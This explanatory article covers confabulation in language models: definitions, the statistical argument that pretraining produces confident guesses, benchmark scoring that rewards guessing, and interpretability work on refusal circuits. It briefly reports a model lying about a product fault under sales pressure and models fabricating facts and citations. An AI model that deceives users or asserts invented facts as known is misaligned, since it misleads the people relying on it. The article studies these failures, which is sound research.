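# Confabulation and Self-Contradiction in Frontier Language Models

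## What confabulation is and how a model answers from memory

Large language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, write by predicting text. Some of what they write is false, and the wording often doesn't show which parts. Most people call this hallucination. Confabulation, a narrower term borrowed from neurology, means a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact.

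In *Knowledge and memory*, the writer Robin Sloan (2025) describes asking Claude, a model made by Anthropic, how to do something with a library, or package of ready-made code, for the programming language Ruby. Claude gave three methods (named operations the library offers) in a row that did not exist. They were good guesses, the same names that Sloan and most Ruby programmers would have typed if pressed to guess. But Sloan searched memory, found no record of learning such a method, and so did not guess. People cannot date everything they know, but on Sloan's account a learned fact comes with "some tag, some tether", and a guess feels different.

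The human check is good but far from perfect. In *Stranger than Fiction*, the philosopher Lisa Bortolotti (2017) retells a classic experiment in which people chose among four identical pairs of nylon stockings. They tended to take the pair furthest to the right, then explained the choice by its softness or colour, apparently without noticing that they were guessing at their own reasons. So the check seems to work better for things like method names than for the causes of one's own behaviour. Sloan also predicts that hallucination will stay a huge problem until some new kind of model lives in the world and accumulates experience. That prediction goes further than the argument supports, since a model with no memory of learning could still have a usable internal signal that a name is unfamiliar.

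### How a model produces an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For Claude one token averages about 3.5 English characters, according to Anthropic's *Glossary*. Given a stretch of text, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software around it picks one, appends it and runs the model again, until the answer is complete. The probability of a whole answer $x_1,\dots,x_n$ to a question $q$ is therefore a product of single steps:

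$$p(x_1,\dots,x_n \mid q)=\prod_{t=1}^{n} p(x_t \mid q, x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

No term in this product measures whether an answer is true. A true answer gets a high probability if training made it likely, and so does a false answer that looks like a correct one, such as a nonexistent method name that follows a library's naming conventions.

The probabilities depend on the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. In pretraining, the developer runs the model over an enormous body of text and repeatedly adjusts the weights to make the token that came next in the text more probable. Post-training then turns this text predictor into an assistant. It includes fine-tuning on further examples and reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rank alternative answers and training favours output like the higher-ranked ones. Both pretraining and post-training can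 favour a confident guess over an admission of ignorance, largely for statistical reasons.

Parametric memory is whatever a model can recall from its weights alone. The context is the text it can read while answering, including the conversation so far, supplied documents, search results, and tool output. Anthropic compares the context to a "working memory". Sloan compares it to a pad of notes that you find beside you when you wake in a hotel room and don't remember writing.

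A document in the context stays there word for word, along with its title and date if someone supplied them. Pretraining leaves the model no such copy to consult. A manual page from 2019, a forum user's wrong guess and the manual page from 2026 all shift the same weights a little, leaving the model with a tendency to produce certain text but no record of where that text came from or when it was true. *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?* (de Boer, Ciampelli and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a lack of source tracking, with models producing fluent text "without metadata or verification of origins". A model will name a source or a year if a user asks for one, but unless the source is in the context, it predicts the citation just as it predicted the claim, and the citation can be just as wrong.

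Parametric memory also ends at the knowledge cutoff, the date after which the training data contains little or nothing. Anthropic gives June 2026 as the cutoff for Claude Fable 5.2, one of the strongest public models of late 2026. The gap between a model's cutoff and the present already exists at release and grows while the model stays in use. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* page, the previous version came out on September 1, 2026 with the same June cutoff and will not be retired before September 2027, when its newest training data will be more than a year old. Coverage before the cutoff is also uneven. Anthropic's *Understanding knowledge gaps in AI models* describes it as solid on frequent topics and thin on "anything rare, recent, or niche", which describes most software libraries.

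Models usually choose the next token partly by chance, which is called sampling. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature $T$, the software raises each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results to add up to one. Suppose a model gives three candidate names probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. At a temperature of 1, it picks them in those proportions. At 0.5, the first name's share rises to about 78%, and at 0 the first name should be picked every time, though Anthropic warns that identical inputs can still give different outputs in practice. If the first name is wrong, lowering the temperature makes the model give that wrong answer more often.

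Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy. *Introduction to Large Language Models (LLMs) for dementia care and research* explains it with a weather forecast. When a calibrated forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain, it should rain on 30% of such days. Likewise, about 80% of the answers a calibrated model gives at 80% confidence are right. A model can be perfectly calibrated and still give mostly false answers on questions where it has only 40% confidence in its best candidate. This becomes a problem for the reader when the model asserts the answer without stating that confidence.

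The alternative is abstention, which means declining to answer or writing "I don't know". Anthropic (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5.5 on factual questions across 41 subjects, without letting it look anything up, and marked each answer right, wrong or declined. Sonnet 5.5 got more questions right than its predecessor, Sonnet 5, but also gave slightly more wrong answers. Both counts can rise together because a model that declines less often has more chances to be right or wrong.

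### Confabulation, hallucination and the quarrel over words

In neurology, a confabulation is a false memory that a person produces without meaning to deceive. Bortolotti describes Henry, a patient with frontal brain damage, who correctly reports that he is married with four children. Asked how long he has been married, he answers four months, though it has been 30 years. Asked how he can have four children after four months of marriage, he says they are adopted, which is also false. Henry sincerely fills the gaps in his memory with whatever is plausible given what else he knows. Bortolotti notes that if he knew his answer was untrue, he would be lying, not confabulating. Bortolotti also prefers to define confabulation by missing evidence rather than by falsehood, because someone without the evidence can give a true answer by accident. By that definition, a model that guesses a method name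 is confabulating even if the guess is right.

In psychiatry, by contrast, a hallucination is a perception with no outside stimulus, such as hearing a voice in a silent room. In *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023) argued that "hallucination" misdescribes language models because they have no sensory experience. They conceded that "confabulation" is less familiar and less evocative.

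The analogy with patients has limits. De Boer and colleagues base it on observable behaviour, since both patients and models fill gaps with coherent material, but they stress that the mechanisms are fundamentally different because a model has no personal past to misremember. The behaviour also differs in how each responds to correction. Confabulating patients hold on to their stories, and the clinical trial *Effectiveness of a neuropsychological treatment for confabulations after brain injury* lists great resistance to the truth among the symptoms, whereas chatbots often back down at the first objection. The blogger "SH", in Skywritings' *On LLM "Hallucination" vs "Confabulation"* (2025), attributes this to training that rewards prompt apology, and adds that a model feels none of the discomfort that drives a person to defend a false story.

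Before chatbots, "hallucination" had a fairly exact technical meaning. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) gives the standard definition of the time: generated text that is nonsensical or unfaithful to the source the system was given, such as an article it had to summarise. Then people began asking models questions without giving them a source, and the word spread to false statements about the world. By September 2025 the digital-literacy researcher Mike Caulfield found it "nearly worthless", as the programmer Simon Willison reported in *Is the LLM response wrong, or have you just failed to iterate it?* (2025). Caulfield objected that people now apply the word to any error or imperfect summary, and wanted to keep it for things made up out of nothing. Caulfield's example was Google's AI mode, which sometimes gave a wrong answer about a photograph of Shirley Slade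 because it had correctly summarised web pages that were wrong.

Others object to the word "hallucination" for different reasons. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy argues that hallucination is all language models do, and that people use the name only when the result is false. *Worth Reading* (2026) reports that the essayist Scott Alexander prefers "shameless guesses", because training rewards right answers and does not penalise wrong ones. Karpathy is right about the mechanism, but his view leaves no word for the failures, which users need to recognise.

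Researchers also use the word "hallucination" inconsistently. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) reviewed 91 papers from five leading conferences and found that only 35% defined hallucination as a confident or plausible error. Of the 24 first authors who answered a survey, a small sample, 23 thought researchers should separate hallucination from expressed uncertainty, but only four said their own work had done so.

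Technical papers give "confabulation" nearly opposite meanings. Kim and colleagues use it only when a model confidently answers a question wrong under every rewording and sampling setting they try, which they take as a sign that the knowledge is missing or out of reach. If some rewording brings out the right answer, they call the error a "semantic illusion". *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* defines a confabulation as a claim that is both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that it changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed used in sampling. In its example, a model is asked about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib and, under identical instructions, sometimes gives the correct protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the incorrect G12D. The wrong answer is a confabulation by this definition but a semantic illusion by Kim and colleagues'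 definition. A detector built for one sense may well miss errors of the other. The broad definition, a false or unsupported statement presented as known, covers both kinds of error.

### Five different errors

Much of the confusion clears up once the errors have separate names.

- An invented fact: ChatGPT told people that the sheet-music service Soundslice could import guitar tablature typed as plain text, a feature it did not have.
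- Stale recall: in December 2026 a model names as a library's newest release the one that was newest in June.
- A misreading of supplied text: a user pastes in a contract with a 30-day notice period, and the model's summary gives 60 days.
- Self-contradiction: the model answers G12C to the sotorasib question, then G12D to the same question under the same conditions.
- A deliberate lie: a model that describes a product's fault when asked plainly denies the fault when its instructions press it to protect sales.

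The Soundslice case comes from Willison's *36 posts tagged "hallucinations"*. The company eventually built the feature because users kept coming to look for it. Another case in the collection shows how hard it can be to tell from the outside what kind of error a tool has made. In May 2026 The New York Times corrected an article that attributed a remark to the Canadian politician Pierre Poilievre. An AI tool had summarized his views and presented the summary as a quotation. A reader of the article could not have told whether the tool had garbled a real speech or had no speech to work from.

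Some errors fit none of the five. For example, a model may reproduce a popular misconception from its training data. De Boer and colleagues would call such a model misinformed rather than confabulating. The difference matters little to the reader, because both kinds of error sound equally confident.

Ordinary prediction can produce each of the first four errors without any intent. When the training data has little text on a subject, the most probable continuation may be a name or a sentence of documentation that nobody ever wrote. An outdated answer is probable because it was correct in thousands of documents, and the weights don't record when it stopped being correct. A misreading can occur when a wording that was common in training outweighs the less common wording on the page. Two answers sampled from the same probabilities can also differ without any change in the model.

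By Bortolotti's criterion, a speaker lies only if they know the statement is untrue, so a tester has to find out what the model answers without pressure and then see whether pressure changes the answer. Anthropic uses a public test called MASK for this and scores it separately from made-up facts. The two scores can move in opposite directions. Sonnet 5.5 scored better than Sonnet 5 on factual questions when Anthropic weighed right answers against wrong ones, but it less often kept its original answer under pressure.

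## Why training produces confident guesses

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, then one of the best open models, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. All three were wrong, as Kalai, a researcher at OpenAI, was born in autumn.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proves that a pretrained model that closely matches its training text will produce errors on facts that follow no pattern, even if the text contains no errors. The paper also argues that post-training could teach a model to abstain, but that the tests developers use to compare models reward guessing.

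### From judging statements to writing them

If a model writes only true statements, anyone can use it to sort true statements from false ones by accepting those it is likely to write and rejecting the rest. So if the training data doesn't contain enough information to do the sorting, no model can learn from that data to write only true statements, unless it gives no answer.

Kalai and colleagues express this as an inequality. Let $\mathcal V$ be the set of valid texts and $\mathcal E$ the set of plausible but false ones, with $|\mathcal V|$ and $|\mathcal E|$ members. Training text follows a probability distribution $p$, which gives no probability to $\mathcal E$. The pretrained model is another distribution, $\hat p$, and its error rate, $\mathrm{err}$, is the total probability it gives to $\mathcal E$.

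The sorting task is a quiz called "Is-It-Valid". Half the items come from the training distribution and half are falsehoods picked at random from $\mathcal E$. The model counts as answering "valid" to an item $x$ if $\hat p(x) > 1/|\mathcal E|$, and "invalid" otherwise. Its share of wrong answers is $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}$. Then, for any such $p$ and any $\hat p$,

$$\mathrm{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}} \;-\; \frac{|\mathcal V|}{|\mathcal E|} \;-\; \delta, \qquad \delta = |\hat p(\mathcal T)-p(\mathcal T)|,$$

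where $\mathcal T$ is the set of texts that the model marks as valid. The fraction $|\mathcal V|/|\mathcal E|$ is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. The last term, $\delta$, compares how much of the model's output falls in $\mathcal T$ with how much of the training text does.

The proof treats the two kinds of quiz mistake separately. If the model accepts a falsehood, it generates that falsehood with a probability above $1/|\mathcal E|$, while the falsehood makes up only $1/(2|\mathcal E|)$ of the quiz. Accepted falsehoods therefore make up at least twice as large a share of the model's output as of the quiz. The true statements that the model rejects make up some share of the training text, and if $\delta$ is small, texts below the threshold must make up about the same share of the model's output. True statements below the threshold can account for at most $|\mathcal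 V|/|\mathcal E|$ of the output, because each has a probability of at most $1/|\mathcal E|$, so the rest of that share must be falsehoods.

If a person's birthday never appears in the training data, there are one right date and 364 wrong ones to choose from. A model with no information gives each date a probability of 1/365, just under the threshold of 1/364, so it rejects them all. It is right on the false half of the quiz and wrong on the true half, so $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}$ is one half. With $\delta$ at zero, the bound is $1 - 1/364$, or 99.7%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, also 99.7%.

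A model that answers "I don't know" to everything makes no errors. This is consistent with the inequality because such a model puts all its probability on a sentence that the training text rarely contains in that place, so its $\delta$ is close to one. But pretraining pushes $\delta$ toward zero. Kalai and colleagues show that $\delta$ equals the slope of the training loss when one scales all the probabilities in $\mathcal T$ up or down together. If $\delta$ isn't near zero, a simple rescaling would predict the text better, and training should make that adjustment.

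The confident wording comes from the same pressure. People who write down a birthday usually just write the date. Kalai and Vempala (2023) point out in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, the forerunner of this work, that a continuation such as "actually never mind, I have no idea" is unlikely when the training text has no such retractions.

### The singleton rate

The more facts a model's training data lacks, the more often the model faces questions like the birthday one. Nobody can count the missing facts directly, but Alan Turing devised a way to estimate them. His method estimates the chance that the next item drawn from a source will be new as the share of draws so far whose item has appeared exactly once.

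Suppose the training data contains 100 million statements of people's birthdays, and 20 million of them are the only mention of that person's birthday. The singleton rate is then 20%. By Turing's estimate, about 20% of further birthday questions from the same source will concern people whose birthday the model has never seen. The singletons only indicate how much is likely to be missing from the data, and the model need not get them wrong, since it could memorise them all.

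For facts of this arbitrary kind, Kalai and colleagues prove that with a probability of at least 99%

$$\mathrm{err} \;\ge\; \mathrm{sr} \;-\; \frac{2}{\min_c|\mathcal E_c|} \;-\; \frac{35+6\ln N}{\sqrt N} \;-\; \delta .$$

Here $N$ is the number of training examples, $\mathcal E_c$ is the set of wrong answers to question $c$, and $\mathrm{sr}$ is the singleton rate: the number of questions that appear exactly once with a real answer, divided by $N$. In the example, the second term is about half a percentage point and the third about one and a half, so a model with $\delta$ at zero would answer at least 18% of birthday questions wrongly. A companion result shows that some calibrated model can have an error rate close to the bound. Models rarely get the capitals of countries wrong. These appear many times in the training data, so their singleton rate is about zero and the bound doesn't imply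 any errors.

The 2023 version of the theorem did not cover questions put to the model or the model's option of declining to answer. The newer version covers both, and it holds even if the training text contains many admissions of ignorance. So cleaning the data and adding "I don't know" to it would not be enough to prevent confident guesses.

In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) tested the link by controlling how often each fact appeared in training. They first trained simple models, which predict each item from the one before it, on 10,000 film records. As the singleton rate rose from 0 to 100%, the share of generated records that were false rose from about 0 to about 50%. The bound allows the false-record rate to be lower than the singleton rate if miscalibration rises too, and miscalibration did rise. They then fine-tuned four small models from the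 T5 and GPT-2 families on invented biographies, and again found fewer false statements at lower singleton rates.

Miao and Kearns also tested the calibration term. Late in the training of the smallest T5 model, they repeated 5% of the examples ten times. This made the model overconfident about those examples, and its rate of false statements fell by about 40%. In the GPT-2 models, the same late repetition raised the rate, while early repetition lowered it by 8 to 10%. So the direction of the singleton effect seems fairly secure, but its exact size isn't, because it varied too much between models to fit one formula. The models were also tiny by current standards, and the journal lists Kalai and Vempala, who proved the theorem, as the reviewers.

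A model may have to guess a method name in a rarely documented software library, just as it may have to guess an obscure person's birthday. Its guess at the method name is probably right more often than one time in 365, because such names follow conventions.

### Why post-training leaves the guessing in place

The theorem covers pretrained models, and post-training moves a model away from its training text. OpenAI's plots for GPT-4, which Kalai and colleagues reprint, show close calibration on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and much worse calibration after reinforcement learning. In principle, a developer could use post-training to replace unfounded answers with "I don't know".

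"Why Language Models Hallucinate" argues that most tests encourage guessing because they give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know." A guess can therefore never score below an abstention, and it scores better on average whenever it has any chance of being right. On 3,650 questions about birthdays it has never seen, a model that always guesses would gain about ten points and make about 3,640 false statements. It would still rank above a model that always abstains, which would score zero.

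"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examines ten popular benchmarks, nine of which grade answers simply as right or wrong. The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale, but its instructions suggest that "I don't know" might earn three or four points, while a fair answer with factual errors earns five or six.

They propose a penalty for wrong answers, stated in the question itself. At a confidence target $t$, a right answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$. A model whose answer has a probability $c$ of being right can expect to score

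$$c-(1-c)\,\frac{t}{1-t},$$

which is above zero exactly when $c > t$. At $t = 0.75$ the penalty is 3. (The 2025 preprint misprints it as 2.) An answer with an 80% chance of being right is then worth $0.8 - 0.2\times 3 = 0.2$ points on average. One with a 70% chance is worth $0.7 - 0.3\times 3 = -0.2$, so abstaining is better. A target of 0.5 gives a penalty of 1 and a target of 0.9 a penalty of 9, while a target of 0 brings back ordinary grading.

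Penalties for wrong answers are an old idea, and some national exams use them. The newer part of the proposal is to tell the model the penalty, and to do so in the main benchmarks instead of in separate hallucination tests that few developers watch. When the penalty is stated, one model can do well under every scoring rule by adjusting how often it answers. Otherwise, whether a cautious or a bold model scores better depends on the rule. Developers can also build stated penalties into the rewards they train on.

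### What the Nature version adds

The peer-reviewed version appeared in Nature in April 2026 under a new title, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. In it, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues compared two small OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. They asked each question plainly, then again with a note that only correct answers earn credit, so the model should make its best guess.

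| Model and instruction | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, plain question | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, plain question | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

On the plain questions, o4-mini answers more questions correctly than GPT-5-mini but also gives more than three times as many wrong answers. When both models are told to guess, GPT-5-mini scores slightly higher, so its lower score on the plain questions came from abstaining, not from knowing less. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) reports the same pattern in a similar comparison, with somewhat different figures. There, o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong, compared with 22% and 26% for GPT-5-mini.

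GPT-5-mini still guessed too much, and when it answered a plain question, it was wrong more often than right. If each error lost a point, its plain answers would score about −5 per hundred questions and o4-mini's about −56, compared with 0 for a program that always printed "I don't know".

The Nature version also tests whether accuracy scoring discourages a simple remedy for errors. In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues ran SimpleQA on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. With the remedy, each model answered a question twice, judged whether its two answers agreed, and abstained if they didn't. If they agreed, the first answer was used. This reduced errors in all four models, but it also reduced accuracy, from 49% to 36% for Grok 4, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the remedy.

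With the scoring rule stated in the question, the remedy raised every model's score. At a penalty of 1, GPT-5 went from 0.18 to 0.30 points per question. With no penalty, the researchers changed the remedy so that the model picked the better of its two answers instead of abstaining, and this still helped slightly. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the remedy. They abstained more as the penalty rose, but not nearly enough, so telling a model the penalty for an error doesn't by itself give it good judgement about when to answer.

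These results support the claim that accuracy scores penalize caution. They are weaker evidence that accuracy scores cause models to guess, because the experiment did not compare models trained under different scoring rules. GPT-5-mini is a partial counterexample, since OpenAI released it even though it scored below its predecessor on accuracy. Kalai and colleagues also concede that users rarely state a confidence threshold, so tests without one are closer to ordinary use.

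### Fine-tuning on facts that are new to the model

Post-training may also add errors. For years researchers suspected that fine-tuning a model on facts it didn't learn in pretraining teaches it to assert things without any basis. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) ran a controlled test of this on one Google model, PaLM 2-S.

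The researchers first asked the model each question many times, with varied examples in the prompt, and called a fact unknown if the model never produced the right answer. Then they fine-tuned it on different mixtures of known and unknown facts. It learned the unknown facts slowly, and got worse on other questions as it did. With an even mixture, test accuracy fell from 43.0% at the best stopping point to 38.8% once the model had memorised every example. Training on unknown facts alone did far more damage. Accuracy on test questions that the original model had reliably answered fell from 95.6% at the best stopping point to 55.8% at the end.

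Stopping training early or removing the unknown facts avoided most of the harm. A third remedy was to keep the questions about unknown facts but change their answers to "I don't know". The model then answered between 56% and 59% of the test questions, and 61.8% of those answers were correct however long training continued.

Gekhman and colleagues thought that the model had probably learned to answer without grounds, because the damage spread to kinds of question not in the fine-tuning data. Later work points to a different main cause. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, found the same effect in three small open models from the Qwen and Llama families. In their main experiment, accuracy on facts the model already knew fell by about 15 percentage points from its peak as the model learned new facts, and stayed level when the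 training data contained no new facts.

They then taught the model the countries of invented places. Some had realistic names, such as "Bergadena", made from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had random codes for names. With a million new facts, accuracy on real places fell by 39 points when the names were realistic, but by at most 4 when they were codes. If fine-tuning had only taught the model a habit of unfounded answering, both sets should have done equal harm. When a model learns that Bergadena is in Greece, it apparently becomes more likely to place Milan there too, because the two names have similar internal representations. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites evidence of a related effect, in which the words of a newly learned answer become more probable even in unrelated contexts.

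On this account, the errors are mostly a kind of forgetting, and developers can prevent much of it. Kaplan and colleagues added a penalty for moving the model's output probabilities away from those of an earlier copy of itself. The drop in performance on known facts shrank from about 15 points to 2, and the model still learned nearly all of the new facts. On ordinary instruction data, the method cut the drop from 7.4 points to 1.7. These results come from models with at most 8 billion parameters, and the test with invented names covered only one kind of fact. Still, they should worry anyone who plans to update a model by fine-tuning it on new software documentation, because the functions in a library's new version tend to have names very like those in the old one, and interference was worst when names were similar.

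### Whether hallucination is avoidable

In 2024, Ziwei Xu, Sanjay Jain and Mohan Kankanhalli argued in *Hallucination is Inevitable* that no language model can be free of hallucination, which they define as any difference between a model's output and the correct output. They use a classic argument from the theory of computation. They number all possible models, then define a set of correct answers that differs from the first model's answer on the first question, from the second model's answer on the second question, and so on, so that every model gets at least one question wrong.

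Kalai and colleagues reply that a model that never hallucinates is easy to build. It could use a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and write "I don't know" to everything else. Their lower bound doesn't rule this out, because it makes errors unavoidable only for models that match their training text, and such a model doesn't (its $\delta$ is large).

Both arguments are valid, but they define failure differently. The 2024 proof requires the output to equal the correct answer, so "I don't know" counts as a failure, just as a false date does. The other argument doesn't count abstentions as failures. That definition is the useful one for someone deciding whether to trust an answer, since an abstention misleads nobody. The "truth" in the 2024 proof is also constructed specifically to make the listed models fail, so the proof doesn't show how often a model will be wrong about ordinary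 questions.

But a lookup table avoids falsehoods because it can do almost nothing that people ask of a language model. Kalai and colleagues themselves cite proofs that, for broad classes of languages, a model that generalises beyond its training data must either produce some invalid text or fail to produce the full range of valid text. OpenAI states that hallucinations are not inevitable "because language models can abstain when uncertain". That is true if the model has a reliable signal of its own uncertainty, but neither the theorem nor the lookup table shows that a general-purpose model has one.

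The bound implies that a model without errors must be badly calibrated, but only in the sense measured by $\delta$, which compares the model's text with its training text. A model that abstains whenever it has less than a 75% chance of being right no longer produces text like its training data, so its $\delta$ may be large, but its confidence can still match its accuracy.

### Errors that the theory doesn't explain

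The theorem about singletons assumes that the training text contains no errors, that each fact has only one wording, and that the questions come from the same source as the training examples. Relaxing these assumptions would probably lead the model to make more errors, so they don't weaken the conclusion much. The theorem also assumes that each answer is random and independent of all the others. That fits birthdays better than most other knowledge, because a model can often work out part of an answer from related facts.

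Invented references to books and articles are harder to explain. A publication usually appears many times, on the author's web page, in catalogues and in other papers' reference lists, so its singleton rate should be low. Kalai and Vempala concluded that there is no statistical reason for a pretrained model to invent references, yet invented references are among the best-known hallucinations. In the Nature version, Kalai and colleagues attribute this to "poor models", meaning that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. This is surely right, but it doesn't explain how the storage or retrieval fails.

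"Why Language Models Hallucinate" better explains another error in the same category. Asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. The model receives the word as four tokens, D, EEP, SEE and K, rather than as separate letters. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that reasons at length before it answers, spelled the word out and found the single D.

The theory also explains little about facts that a model has learned but doesn't reliably produce. When Gekhman and colleagues sorted their questions, PaLM 2-S always gave the right answer to 24% of them in its most probable response, never gave it to 36%, and gave it only some of the time to the other 40%. When asked for the capital of Toledo District in Belize, the model correctly answered Punta Gorda with some sets of examples in the prompt, but answered Belmopan with others. Its weights held some connection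 between the district and the right town, but whether it gave that answer depended on details irrelevant to the question. Kaplan and colleagues suspect that some of the knowledge lost in fine-tuning is likewise still stored but harder to recall. A bound based on how often facts appear in the training data can't distinguish a fact that the model never stored from one that it fails to retrieve.

Finally, the proofs assume what Kalai and Vempala call an "unchanging world", in which each statement is permanently valid or invalid. They therefore don't cover stale recall. A function that appeared in thousands of tutorials before its removal is far from a singleton, so the bound gives no reason to expect an error about it.

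## What happens inside a model that answers without knowing

A model can abstain when it should only if something inside it differs between the questions it can answer and those it can't. Researchers have found such a difference in several models, but it mostly reflects whether the subject of a question is familiar, which is a poor guide to whether the model has stored the particular fact.

As a model reads, it keeps a long list of numbers for each token, called a hidden state, which dozens of layers update in turn. In each layer, attention copies information from earlier tokens to later ones, and then a network of simple units called neurons transforms each hidden state separately. A concept often corresponds to a direction in the space of hidden states, and researchers call that direction, or the unit that detects it, a feature. Recording when a feature is active gives researchers only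 a correlation. To learn whether the feature influences the answer, they have to change it while the model runs and see whether the output changes.

### A refusal that familiar names switch off

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) studies Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's lightweight production model at the time. The researchers first trained a substitute for the model's neurons, made of 30 million features that often match recognisable concepts. For a given prompt, they mapped which features raised or lowered the activity of others in producing the next token. Because the substitute copies the model imperfectly, they treated each map as a hypothesis and tested it by changing features in Claude itself.

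One example uses the name Michael Batkin, which Claude doesn't recognise. Without the chat formatting, Claude continued the words "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with pickleball. This is ordinary prediction, since the next word should be a sport and the model doesn't know which one Batkin plays. When a user asked Claude in a chat which sport Batkin plays, it apologised and wrote that it could find no definitive record of such a sports figure.

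In the second case, features related to sport pushed the model towards naming a sport, but a group of "can't answer" features pushed harder towards the apology. The "can't answer" group receives input from features that are active in any conversation between a user and an assistant, so refusal seems to be the default. "Unknown name" features, which also appear to be on by default whenever a name comes up, also activate this group. When the question is about Michael Jordan, features specific to him activate "known entity" and "known answer" features, which suppress the "can't answer" group, and Claude answers "Basketball".

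The interventions mostly supported this account. When Lindsey and colleagues activated the "known answer" features during the Batkin question, Claude named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. When they suppressed those features during the Jordan question, Claude sometimes gave answers such as "Hypothetical". But activating the "unknown name" features wasn't enough to make Claude refuse the Jordan question, and the changes generally had to be large relative to the features' normal activity to have an effect. The researchers concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism.

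The circuit fails when a name is familiar but the model lacks the requested fact. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, Claude named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field that he didn't write. It declined to name a paper by Josh Batson, one of the researchers on the study. Several of the "known" features from the Jordan question were weakly active during the Karpathy question, and Claude declined to answer it when the researchers suppressed those features strongly enough.

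An author's familiar name can be enough to stop a model from refusing, and the model then produces the most plausible title. This may help to explain why false references are so common, which the statistical theory of singletons does not. A question about a nonexistent method in a popular software library also combines a familiar name with a detail the model can't know, although Lindsey and colleagues didn't test one.

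Their evidence comes from a few selected prompts. The maps gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published were successes. So the study shows that the circuit exists in a commercial model, but not what share of the model's confabulations it causes. Claude 3.5 Haiku, from October 2024, was also a small model for its time, so the result may not carry over to the strongest models of 2026.

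### Steering recognition in open models

Four months earlier, *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) had reported similar features in models with public weights: Google's Gemma 2 (2 and 9 billion parameters) and Meta's Llama 3.1 (8 billion). The study used many more questions, so it could measure how often changing the features altered the output.

They took basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata, a public database, and tested each model on facts about them. An entity counted as known if the model got at least two facts right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. The researchers then used sparse autoencoders, networks that break a hidden state down into a small number of active features. For each feature $j$ they computed

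$$s_j^{\text{known}} = f_j^{\text{known}} - f_j^{\text{unknown}},$$

where $f_j^{\text{known}}$ and $f_j^{\text{unknown}}$ are the shares of known and unknown entities on which the feature is active. A feature that is active on every known entity and no unknown one scores 1. To avoid a feature that works only for films, say, they chose the one whose lowest score across the four types was highest. Reversing the subtraction gave them a feature for unknown entities. It was active on "Wilson Brown", a made-up player, and on "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine", which are each one word away from a famous title.

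To steer a model, they added a multiple of the feature's direction $d$ to the hidden state $x$ at the end of the name and at the tokens that close the user's message:

$$x^{\text{new}} = x + \alpha d.$$

They tried this on the chat version of Gemma 2 2B with 100 questions about unknown entities. Adding the unknown-entity direction made the model refuse almost all of them. Adding the known-entity direction reduced refusals only slightly, but it made the model invent an answer about Wilson Brown, whom it had previously declined to discuss. Removing the unknown-entity direction from the model's weights reduced refusals much more. Steering had weaker effects in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. The added vector was also large, with about twice the magnitude of the hidden state.

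The unknown-entity direction also seems to affect recall. In the later layers of these models, certain attention heads carry facts from the name to the position where the answer begins. These heads attend less to unknown names, and adding the direction reduced their attention even to known ones.

Ferrando and colleagues found these features in the base model, before any chat training, and the same features controlled refusals in the chat version. Pretraining apparently produces a signal for familiar names, which post-training then connects to refusing. The signal is much less closely tied to the model's answers about its own knowledge. When the researchers asked Gemma 2 2B whether it was sure it knew an entity, it leaned towards "yes" even for unknown ones.

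### Wrong facts about familiar subjects

*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives an idea of how often familiarity misleads. The researchers gave Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B 12,293 sentences to complete, each about one fact. For each wrong answer, they blocked the model's attention to the subject's name and measured how much the output probabilities changed. If the change was larger than the average for correct answers, they counted the error as driven by an association with the subject.

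A model may complete "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with Chicago because its training data often mentions Obama and Chicago together. Errors with a smaller change than the average for correct answers counted as unassociated. One example is giving Portland as the birthplace of Brenda Johnston, about whom the model has learned nothing. This dividing line is somewhat arbitrary, since some correct answers must also fall below the average.

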